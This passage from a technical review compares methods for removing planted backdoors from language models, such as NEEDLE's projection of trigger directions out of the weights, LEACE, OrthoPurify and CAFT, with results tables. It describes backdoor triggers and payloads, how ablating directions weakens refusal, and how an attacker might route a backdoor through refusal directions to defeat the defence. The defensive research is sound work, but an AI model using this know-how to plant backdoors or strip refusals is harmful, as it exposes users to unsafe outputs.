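|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| r | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
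| v₁, v₂ and v₃ | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
| All four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

Ablating the three extra directions reduced refusals more than ablating r did, partly because it removed more of the activation, as the larger effect of the matching controls shows. But compared with the average of those controls, ablating the three directions still lowered refusals by 44 points on Gemma and 20 on Qwen, while ablating r lowered them by 35 and 15. The extra directions therefore affect refusal, though they may also represent other things.

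The random controls also show that disturbing a model can reduce refusals even when the disturbance avoids these four directions. Qwen still refused 44% of the requests with all four removed at that layer, so the subspace does not contain everything the model uses to refuse.

### The cost of removing the direction without protection

Kim and colleagues projected the insult backdoor's direction out of the weights without protecting refusal. On Gemma, the harmful-response rate rose by 14.01 percentage points, from 47.5% to 61.5%, or about 105 more of the 749 requests. On Qwen, it rose by 12.77 points, from 37.4% to 50.2%.

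A defender would not have foreseen the result on Gemma from either of the other tests. The backdoor direction's cosine with r was only 0.11, and the KL divergence on clean prompts was 0.04 nats. The full NEEDLE edit, which protects refusal, had a slightly higher KL divergence of 0.05 nats but raised the harmful-response rate by much less.

KL can stay low despite the damage because Kim and colleagues compute it on ordinary requests, which the model would not be expected to refuse. Even on harmful requests, averaging over tokens would obscure much of the damage, since the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal. Suppose an edit cuts the probability that a response begins with a refusal from 0.9 to 0.1. If the only two options are refusing and not refusing, the divergence is 1.76 nats at one token, but this adds less than 0.01 to the average over a 200-token response.

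The increase in harmful responses may come partly from general disturbance to the model, as the random controls suggest. A fair control for the weight edit would remove an equally large component along an unrelated direction from the same layers, but Kim and colleagues report no such control. They found that protecting r alone reduced the increase on Gemma only to 11.62 points, while protecting all four directions reduced it to about 7. This suggests that much of the increase came from overlap with the other three directions.

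The effect on refusal also depends on how the defender estimates the backdoor's direction. The results above use a direction averaged over all generated tokens. When Kim and colleagues instead used the last prompt token on Qwen, they also disabled most of the backdoor, and the harmful-response rate fell by 5 points. Averaging over the response compares insults with helpful answers. The resulting direction may include some of what the model uses to refuse, since insults and refusals both fail to help the user. The last prompt token may avoid this problem because it comes before either response begins, but on Gemma, removing the direction estimated there did not stop the backdoor.

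### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the fixed template text that follows it. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepts.

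Zhao and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction by contrasting refused with accepted requests at the end of the template. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 on Llama 2, but adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests.

To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests did the reverse. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No". This result is ambiguous because a refusal might also begin with "No", so the direction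 could have changed the model's assessment of harm while also pushing it towards that word. Subtracting the refusal direction is more informative because it tended to make the model answer "Certainly" for harmless requests, whereas subtracting a direction that represented harm should have made "No" more likely.

A backdoor could affect the model's representation of refusal or of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, whereas persuasive prompts can make it represent the request as harmless. Projection would be a bad way to remove a jailbreak backdoor that made harmful requests appear harmless to the model. Suppose that harmless requests have a component of 0 along the harmfulness direction, harmful ones have 4, and the trigger reduces that 4 to 0. The backdoor's direction is then the harmfulness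 direction with its sign reversed, and ablating it sets the component to 0 for every request. The model would then process all harmful requests as it previously processed triggered ones, so the jailbreak would work without the trigger.

The defender would notice this extreme case, because triggered prompts would still produce harmful answers. Partial overlap would be harder to spot. It is unclear how common the problem is, because none of the three payloads Kim and colleagues tested was a jailbreak. The backdoored Llama 2 model in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* may be an example of the problem, since its trigger moved harmful prompts closer to harmless ones.

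Removing the harmfulness direction would affect refusal and also disable a way of detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, that detects these requests from the model's own activations at the end of the instruction. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe text. Fine-tuning models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests made them accept other harmful requests, but barely changed the signal the classifier uses. A defender could therefore still use the classifier to monitor a model that had stopped refusing.

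Protecting Kim and colleagues' refusal subspace may not prevent this. They built it by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so the contrast mostly leaves out harmfulness. Some may remain if the model refused the more blatant requests, but no one has yet measured the overlap between backdoor directions and a harmfulness direction.

### Evidence that capability is separable

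Capability seems easier to preserve. Removing the insult backdoor's direction without protection lowered the backdoored models' average scores on five benchmarks by only 0.26% for Gemma and 1.53% for Qwen.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SafeSeek* for a backdoor in language models with about eight billion parameters. They trained binary masks to find the smallest set of components responsible for the backdoor. Disabling a set that made up 0.42% of the model reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and kept over 99% of the model's general performance. Because their training objective rewarded masks that left clean behaviour unchanged, the result shows that a harmless removal exists but doesn't show that a defender would find one by taking a difference of means.

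Yu and colleagues also disabled the components they had linked to the model's refusals. Harmful requests then succeeded 96.9% of the time, up from 0.8%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capability. Good scores on capability benchmarks are therefore no evidence that an edit has preserved refusal.

More evidence comes from image models. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They tested whether its weights are disentangled, meaning that one change to the weights affects only triggered images and another affects only clean ones. To estimate the change responsible for the backdoor, they fine-tuned the backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label. If θ_b is the vector of all the backdoored model's weights and θ_(b+t) the vector after this extra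 training, the cleaned model is

θ_clean = θ_b − α (θ_(b+t) − θ_b)

where α controls the strength of the removal. They chose its value using a validation set. The table gives results for a trigger consisting of a small visible patch.

| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy after removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 1.3% |
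| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet-1K | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 2.0% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues emphasise that the cleaned models keep about 95% of their accuracy or more, but the original CLIP model already had most of that accuracy before the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 7.7 points and removing the backdoor took away 3.4, or 44% of the gain. The share of the gain lost was 29% on SUN397 and 12% on CIFAR-100. The backdoor could therefore be only partly separated from what the model learnt alongside it.

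Separation was better in a larger CLIP model. In a different experiment, where the researchers planted backdoors using captioned images, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.8 points in the smaller model and by 0.5 to 2.2 points in the larger one.

These results carry over to language models only in part. Both they and the language model results support the view that removing a backdoor need not damage unrelated abilities. But CLIP does not refuse requests, so the experiments could not test the overlap with refusal, which caused most of the damage in Gemma and Qwen. A change to the weights also differs from a direction in the residual stream. The vector that Abdelraheem and colleagues subtract covers all the weights they trained, and it can change the output of many layers along many directions. Even perfect separation between two such vectors would not show that projection can separate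 the corresponding activations.

### What linear erasure guarantees

The theory of linear concept erasure gives exact results about what a projection can remove. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived an edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Here the concept would be whether the prompt contains the trigger. For a concept with two values, their formula reduces to

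x′ = x − [δᵀ Σ⁺ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁺ δ)] δ

where x is an activation, δ the difference of means, μ the mean of all activations, Σ their covariance matrix and Σ⁺ its pseudoinverse.

After this edit, triggered and clean prompts have the same mean activation, so a linear classifier trained on the edited activations can do no better, in expected loss, than one that ignores its input. Ablating the plain difference of means also makes the means equal, so it gives the same guarantee. Ablating NEEDLE's adjusted direction does not give this guarantee. In the earlier three-dimensional example, it left the triggered mean 1.6 times as long as the clean one, and a linear classifier could use that difference.

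LEACE can change activations less than ordinary ablation does. Suppose that δ = (1, 0), the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Ordinary ablation sets the first coordinate to its mean on every prompt, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets it to the value predicted from the second coordinate, which reduces the mean squared change to 1 and keeps the information that the two coordinates share.

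The guarantee does not cover everything a defender needs:

- It applies only to linear classifiers, whereas later layers of a transformer are non-linear. In the earlier case of a trigger that raises a coordinate on half of the prompts and lowers it on the rest, a layer that responds to the coordinate's size could still detect the trigger.
- It concerns expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have a useful AUROC when the group means are equal. If a score is 0 on every clean prompt, 1 on 90% of triggered prompts and −9 on the rest, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.
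- It holds over all prompts together, not within each kind. If a trigger raises a coordinate by 1 on coding requests and lowers it by 1 on an equal number of other requests, LEACE finds no difference to remove. A backdoor that inserts an API key into code could still use that signal.

The guarantee also covers only information about the trigger, not the model's behaviour. The smallest change to the activations may not change refusals the least, because a small shift along a refusal direction can affect refusals more than a large shift elsewhere. A related method, SPLINCE, addresses this by also preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as whether the model refuses. The two requirements conflict if the trigger and refusal shift the mean activation along the same line, since no linear edit can both erase that shift and preserve it. A backdoor that makes the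 model refuse comes closest to this case.

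## Projecting the direction out of the weights

Directional ablation has to run every time the model processes a token. A permanent edit to the weights, called weight orthogonalisation, can have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues introduced it as a way to stop chat models from refusing, not as a defence against backdoors. Let W be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, such as the output matrix of an attention block or an MLP. For a unit vector b, the edited matrix is

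W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Each column of W is a vector that the matrix can add to the stream. The row vector bᵀW contains each column's component along b, and the edit subtracts that multiple of b from the column. Afterwards bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix writes nothing along b for any input.

Projecting the direction out of the weights matches ablation exactly only if the defender edits every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings. In NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues edit only the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34, using a separate direction for each layer. The embeddings and the first 11 layers can still write along layer 20's direction, and so can layer 19, because its edit removed a slightly different direction. NEEDLE therefore stops the edited layers from adding to the backdoor's signal but does not erase what is already in the stream.

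The effect of such an edit can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2-7B, 79.9% of harmful requests succeeded without a system prompt, but only 22.6% did with the model's default one. They found no such gap in the 7B Qwen model. Kim and colleagues do not report varying the system prompt, so it is unknown whether a backdoor that NEEDLE disables could still work under a different one.

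### Removing the backdoor without touching refusal

The plain edit also removes any part of refusal that lies along b. To prevent this, NEEDLE protects the four refusal directions that Kim and colleagues estimated for each layer. If these directions are the columns of a matrix R, the new weights W* have to meet two conditions:

bᵀW* = 0 and RᵀW* = RᵀW

The second condition means that the change to each column must be perpendicular to all four refusal directions. The part of b that meets this requirement is

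u = b − R(Rᵀb)

and the smallest change that satisfies both conditions is a multiple of u. Subtracting ku from a column w lowers its component along b by k(b · u), which equals k‖u‖². Cancelling the whole component b · w therefore takes k = (b · w)/‖u‖², and for the full matrix this gives

W* = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Suppose b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the only refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0), and one column of W is w = (5, 5, 2). The component of w along b is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The plain edit subtracts 7b = (4.2, 5.6, 0). The protected edit uses u = (0, 0.8, 0), with ‖u‖² = 0.64, and subtracts 7u/‖u‖² = (0, 8.75, 0). The table also includes a more cautious edit that projects u out of the column.

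| Edit | Column afterwards | Component along r | Component along b | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5, 2) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Plain | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0.8 | 0 | 7 |
| Projecting out u | (5, 0, 2) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Protected | (5, −3.75, 2) | 5 | 0 | 8.75 |

The plain edit removes 84% of the column's refusal component. Projecting out u keeps the whole refusal component but leaves a component of 3 along b, because the protected first coordinate still contributes to it. The protected edit removes that remainder by making the second coordinate negative enough to cancel the first coordinate's contribution along b.

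This compensation makes the protected edit 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the plain one, where c is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, because ‖u‖ = √(1 − c²). In the example c is 0.6, so the factor is 1.25. With the average overlaps that Kim and colleagues measured, the factor is about 1.02 for the API-key backdoor on Gemma, 1.24 for the insult backdoor on Qwen and 1.96 for the refusal backdoor on Qwen. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and no edit could satisfy both conditions. An attacker who knew about the method might exploit this by training a backdoor to work through the refusal directions.

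The two conditions also protect less than they seem to. A column that writes only refusal, (5, 0, 0), becomes (5, −3.75, 0). Its refusal component is intact, but it now writes a second component along with refusal, and later layers may respond to that too. This could be one reason harmful responses still become more common after most of NEEDLE's edits.

### Correcting drift from layer to layer

Keeping RᵀW fixed guarantees the same refusal output only for the same input. Editing layer 12 changes the activations that layer 13 receives, so layer 13's refusal output can change even though its own edit kept RᵀW fixed. These differences can accumulate over 23 layers.

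NEEDLE deals with this by working upwards from layer 12. At each layer it applies the protected edit to the attention and MLP output matrices and runs the partly edited model on stored prompts and responses. It then compares the refusal components of the stream with those of the backdoored model. If h is the original activation and h̄ the new one, the shortfall is

d = Rᵀ(h − h̄)

which is four numbers at each token position. A second change to the MLP output matrix tries to supply this shortfall. It has the form VC, where C predicts d from the activations of the MLP's hidden units and V turns the four predicted numbers into a vector for the residual stream.

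Writing directly along R would bring back some of b, so NEEDLE uses

V = R − u(bᵀR)/‖u‖²

In the example, V is (1, −0.75, 0). Adding V supplies one unit of refusal, and V's component along b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Kim and colleagues fit C on four token positions from each of 300 responses, 200 to harmful requests and 100 to clean prompts. That gives 1,200 observations, fewer than the number of hidden units, so many choices of C would fit them perfectly. Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so has a unique solution. Two other regression methods gave similar results.

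For the refusal backdoor, they add triggered prompts to this data and set the target to the model's refusal components without the trigger. This teaches the MLP to stop refusing when the trigger is present, so the correction serves to remove the backdoor as much as to protect the model. They do not report how well NEEDLE removes this backdoor without the correction.

The parts were tested separately on Gemma with the insult backdoor and the trigger "BadMagic". The table gives changes relative to the backdoored model, with capability loss averaged over five benchmarks.

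| Edit | ASR | Change in harmful-response rate | Capability loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, layers 12–34 | 5.5% | +14.0 points | 0.26% | 0.04 |
| Protected, no correction, layers 12–34 | 2.0% | +6.7 points | −0.31% | 0.04 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | +5.8 points | 0.21% | 0.05 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–22 | 0.0% | +2.5 points | 3.45% | 0.21 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–34 | 0.0% | +2.1 points | 4.05% | 0.22 |

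Protecting the refusal subspace provides most of the benefit. The correction lowers the harmful-response rate by another 0.9 points, or about seven of the 749 requests, which is too few to show that the correction helps. The order of editing matters only because of the correction. The directions stay fixed, so the protected edit alone would produce the same weights in any order.

The choice of layers matters more. Including the early layers removes the backdoor completely and more than halves the increase in harmful responses, but it also reduces the model's capability by 3% to 4% and quadruples the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues take these drawbacks as a reason to leave the early layers alone. A defender who worried more about harmful answers than about benchmark scores could reasonably include them.

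### Results on six attacks

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The six attacks combine three payloads (an insult, a refusal and a fake API key) with two triggers, "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year. They compared it with four defences that all continue training the backdoored model:

- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean prompts and answers from the Alpaca dataset.
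- OSFT uses the same 100 examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt, so that the model learns to answer normally despite it.
- CROW also fine-tunes on clean examples, with a penalty if activations change direction sharply between consecutive layers.
- BD-VAX suppresses components that planted backdoors have in common and then fine-tunes.

These are the averages over the six attacks. A negative capability loss is a gain.

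| Model and defence | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful-response rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no defence | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 points | 0.03 |
| Gemma, SFT | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 points | 0.54 |
| Gemma, OSFT | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 points | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 points | 0.64 |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 points | 0.73 |
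| Qwen, no defence | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 points | 0.11 |
| Qwen, SFT | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 points | 0.57 |
| Qwen, OSFT | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 points | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 points | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR on both models and changes the output on clean prompts least. CROW's average ASR on Gemma is close to NEEDLE's, but CROW damages the model badly.

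The insult backdoor's true success rate after NEEDLE is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the keyword test also counts some innocent answers as hits. The accidental trigger rate, measured on clean prompts, gives an idea of how many. After NEEDLE, Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor scored a hit on 3% of triggered prompts and 3% of clean ones. In the other three insult models, hits were rarer on triggered prompts than on clean ones. By this measure, nothing of the insult backdoor remained in any of the four models, but some of the refusal backdoor remained in Qwen, where 11.5% or 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced a hit, depending on the trigger, compared with at most 1.5% of clean prompts.

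Kim and colleagues consider the refusal backdoor the hardest case because the method protects the very behaviour that the trigger activates.

### The comparison with fine-tuning on triggered prompts

OSFT is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because both need the trigger, whereas SFT, CROW and BD-VAX do not. OSFT's average of about 29% combines two very different outcomes. The table gives the ASR for each attack.

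| Payload and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| API key, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| API key, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

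OSFT did better than NEEDLE on seven of the eight attacks that do not involve code. Its average over those eight was 0.4%, compared with 5.0% for NEEDLE. The differences for insults are too small to matter, but three of the four refusal results clearly favour OSFT.

NEEDLE's lower overall average comes entirely from the API-key backdoor, where the two methods used different prompts. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding requests, while OSFT trained the model on general Alpaca instructions with the trigger added, paired with ordinary answers. But the attackers had already trained the model to answer normally when the trigger appeared in a request unrelated to code, so most of OSFT's examples repeated existing behaviour and gave little training signal to change the model's behaviour on code. A fair test would run OSFT on 100 triggered coding requests with clean answers, but Kim and colleagues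 do not report one.

CROW trained on the same Alpaca examples and reduced the API-key backdoor on Gemma to 2.5% and 0%, so unsuitable prompts do not explain every failure. They are still a plausible reason for OSFT's poor results, and the comparison does not show that projection removes code backdoors better than fine-tuning with equally well-chosen data.

NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in what it does to refusal. The next table gives harmful-response rates before and after each defence.

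| Payload and trigger | Gemma before | NEEDLE | OSFT | Qwen before | NEEDLE | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 47.5% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 37.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Insult, year | 64.3% | 67.3% | 43.3% | 57.0% | 28.5% | 37.4% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 6.8% | 15.9% | 18.7% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 23.4% |
| Refusal, year | 4.4% | 8.7% | 23.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 18.7% |
| API key, "BadMagic" | 23.1% | 24.0% | 36.3% | 24.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
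| API key, year | 23.4% | 23.9% | 35.8% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 25.2% |

On the models with a refusal backdoor, OSFT removed the backdoor almost completely but made harmful answers roughly three to sixteen times as common. NEEDLE usually left more of the backdoor and did less damage. Part of the increase under OSFT may come from fine-tuning on helpful answers in general, because plain SFT also raised the harmful-response rate of all four refusal models. A defender could try adding harmful requests paired with safe refusals to the OSFT data. None of the four defences in the comparison did this, whereas NEEDLE had 200 responses to harmful requests.

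The case for NEEDLE is weaker for the insult backdoor. OSFT gave a lower harmful-response rate in three of the four insult models and higher average capability in all four. NEEDLE was better only on KL divergence, which is lower for models that stay closer to the backdoored model.

NEEDLE's average safety gain on Qwen depends on a single attack. On the insult backdoor with the year trigger, the harmful-response rate fell by 28.5 points. Without that attack, the rate rises by 1.2 points on average. The large fall is welcome, but the method aims to leave refusal unchanged. The fine-tuning defences also lowered the same model's rate, to between 35% and 37%, so the edit may have undone some of the harm the poisoned training did to refusal. On Gemma, however, the rate for the same attack rose slightly after the edit.

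### Instruction following

IFEval is one of the five benchmarks in the capability averages. For each defence, the table gives the mean IFEval score over the six attacks and the worst change on any single attack.

| Defence | Gemma, mean score | Gemma, worst change | Qwen, mean score | Qwen, worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | 69.8% | – |
| NEEDLE | 70.9% | −3.1 points | 68.9% | −4.4 points |
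| SFT | 72.4% | −2.0 points | 74.6% | +2.8 points |
| OSFT | 71.6% | −3.0 points | 73.2% | −3.1 points |
| CROW | 43.1% | −42.0 points | 58.1% | −18.9 points |
| BD-VAX | 73.6% | +0.6 points | 77.1% | +5.6 points |

NEEDLE caused no clear overall loss of instruction following in these tests. The average score fell by 0.2 points on Gemma and 1.0 on Qwen, with some individual models scoring higher and others lower. With 541 prompts, a single score near 70% has a margin of error of about four points, although using the same prompts before and after the edit makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The largest fall, from 74.1% to 69.7%, was on the Qwen model with the API-key backdoor and the year trigger. That model's coding score changed little on one benchmark and rose on the other.

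Most of the fine-tuning defences improved instruction following, and BD-VAX did so for all 12 models. The poisoned training may have weakened this ability, and later training on clean examples may have restored it. Scores for the models before poisoning would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues do not give them. If this explanation is right, NEEDLE leaves the damage in place because its changes are small.

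CROW's capability loss on Gemma came mainly from IFEval and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, its scores were mostly above or close to the backdoored model's.

### A larger model and full fine-tuning

The main experiments used four-billion-parameter models with backdoors planted by LoRA. Kim and colleagues also tried the insult backdoor with "BadMagic" on Gemma-3-12B-IT, where NEEDLE reduced ASR from 100% to 0.5% and left the harmful-response rate unchanged. NEEDLE also removed nearly all of the backdoor from the two smaller models after full fine-tuning, but harmful responses rose by 1.3 points on Gemma and 2.5 on Qwen. The KL divergence was 0.01 nats in all three cases.

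These results make it less likely that the method works only because LoRA restricts a backdoor to a few directions. They are weaker evidence that the method weakens safety less in larger models. The attackers trained these three models on extra data that the original insult models were not trained on, including 500 harmful requests with safe refusals, and this could explain the smaller increase in harmful responses. All three tests also used the insult backdoor, which NEEDLE already removed well, rather than the refusal backdoor, which it removed least completely.

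Kim and colleagues say the main limitation of NEEDLE is that it requires a known trigger. They report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between models trained on the same poisoned data.

### Projecting without the trigger

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, described a method that compares weights, so the defender does not need to know the trigger. They studied models in which a small adapter translates the output of an image encoder into input for a language model. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter so that an image containing the trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol". The defender has the adapter's original weights and a few clean examples.

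Their method, OrthoPurify, starts from the weight update ΔW, the suspect weights minus the original ones. A singular value decomposition gives the input directions to which the update responds most strongly, and OrthoPurify keeps the top five. It then compares them with the top five directions of a clean update by matching the two sets as closely as possible and measuring the angles that remain. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most angles were below 30° for all six attacks, but one direction was always more than 70° away from anything in the clean update. OrthoPurify treats any direction beyond 50° as belonging to the backdoor. If d is the only such direction, the cleaned weights are

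W_clean = W − ΔW d dᵀ

OrthoPurify's projection acts on the matrix's input, whereas NEEDLE's acts on its output. After OrthoPurify's edit, the component of the input along d no longer affects the output of the fine-tuned part of the matrix, but the original part still uses it. NEEDLE removes b from the matrix's entire output, including what the model learnt before the attack. OrthoPurify can be more selective because the defender has the original weights, which NEEDLE does not require.

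The defender rarely has a clean update to compare with, so Yang and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning the original adapter on clean examples for 2 to 16 steps. After two steps with eight examples each, the directions found using this substitute had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. The method lets defenders tell which strong direction in an update belongs to the backdoor, which Zhong and Raghunathan's decomposition did not.

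Removing the suspicious directions from the update reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in the paper's verification test. Keeping only those directions also gave a low ASR, so the backdoor needed parts of the update that it shared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports that the complete method brought ASR close to zero on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

The comparison depends on the clean examples resembling the data for the model's real task. If a developer fine-tuned the model for another legitimate purpose, that training would also create directions that are missing from the reference, and OrthoPurify might remove them. The method finds a new set of directions for each model and does not test whether projecting out a direction from one backdoor would remove another backdoor.

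### Ablating directions during training

A developer who suspects that training data contains a backdoor can also intervene before the model learns it. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) to control what a model generalises from its training data. The developer chooses directions in advance and projects them out of the activations on every training step. A weight change that only moves the activations along a chosen direction then has no effect on the output, so it cannot reduce the training loss and training does not reinforce it. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

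CAFT therefore prevents a backdoor from forming but does not remove one from a finished model. It suits a company that fine-tunes a model on outside data, but not someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues applied CAFT to the SAE features that they had found in several backdoors. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. These are the ASRs they give for Qwen3-8B:

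| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Watching | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Country-conditioned advice | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Sentiment | 100.00% | 8.57% |

The last two rows are the better test of sharing, because Mahmoud and colleagues selected the features using jailbreak and Watching. These results suggest that a developer could block some backdoors without having seen them. But refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and on Gemma-3-4B the ASR for country-conditioned advice fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

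The drop may have causes other than blocking the features. Ablating any set of directions might slow learning in general, including learning of the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen features, and no measure of whether the models still learnt the legitimate part of the training data. On the Gemma models, they also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for CAFT, a tenth of their usual value. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the usual rate, the lower rate could account for some of the difference on those models.

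Their evidence that CAFT preserves capability is incomplete. They measured it with MMLU, whose questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. These are the averages over five backdoors:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 24.7% |

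The scores for the first three models suggest that CAFT does no more harm to general knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning. The two Qwen models scored at chance with both methods, so either the training had ruined them or the test did not work properly. Either way, their scores cannot show that CAFT preserved general knowledge. There are no MMLU scores for Qwen3-8B, the model used for the four ASR results above.

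### Pooling several backdoors into one edit

None of these experiments tests whether projecting a direction derived from several known backdoors out of the weights disables an unknown one. Kim and colleagues estimate new directions for every attack, and Mahmoud and colleagues pool several backdoors but ablate the result during training. A published test of this weight edit is hard to find, although one may exist.

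The closest method is Locphylax, which plants known backdoors and then fine-tunes them away. For one case study in *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that started its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They planted two more triggers that both produced "What can I say". In the final layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger then clustered with prompts containing the planted triggers. In a middle layer, they found the pattern too complex to describe systematically.

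Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to overwriting. They argue that the defender's planted backdoors are so strong that the attacker's trigger starts to produce their response too, and that similar responses have similar activations near the output. The similarity would then come from planting the backdoors and need not reflect a direction they shared with the attacker's backdoor beforehand. The evidence for clustering comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving angles, so they cannot show that the triggers shift activations in the same direction.

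Planting backdoors might still prepare a model for projection if the attacker's trigger comes to rely on the same direction as the planted backdoors. Lin and colleagues did not test this idea. Their fine-tuning reduced the average ASR to between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models that attackers had backdoored by fine-tuning.

The algebra of a pooled edit would be simple. If the columns of B are directions from several backdoors and U = B − R(RᵀB) is the part of them outside the refusal subspace, then

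W* = W − U(UᵀU)⁻¹BᵀW

removes all of them and leaves the refusal components unchanged. The closer any combination of these directions comes to the refusal subspace, the larger the edit has to be. If two of the directions were nearly identical, the edit would also remove the small difference between them as if it were a direction of its own, even if it were only estimation noise, so the defender would do better to merge them first. Each distinct direction removes another dimension from what the edited layers can write, including on clean prompts.

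## How projection compares with activation steering

Activation steering also changes a model's behaviour along a direction, usually by adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that represents it, and add the vector at certain layers during generation. In the simplest version, the vector is the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over many pairs makes it more reliable. If the pairs consist of triggered and clean prompts, the average is the same difference of means that a defender would use as the starting estimate for projection.

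### Four interventions on the same numbers

In the earlier three-dimensional example, one triggered activation had a component of 7 along the backdoor direction d, and the clean mean had a component of 0.6. The table shows how four interventions affect these two components.

| Intervention | Triggered (7 before) | Clean (0.6 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 7d from every activation | 0 | −6.4 |
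| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Set the component to the clean mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
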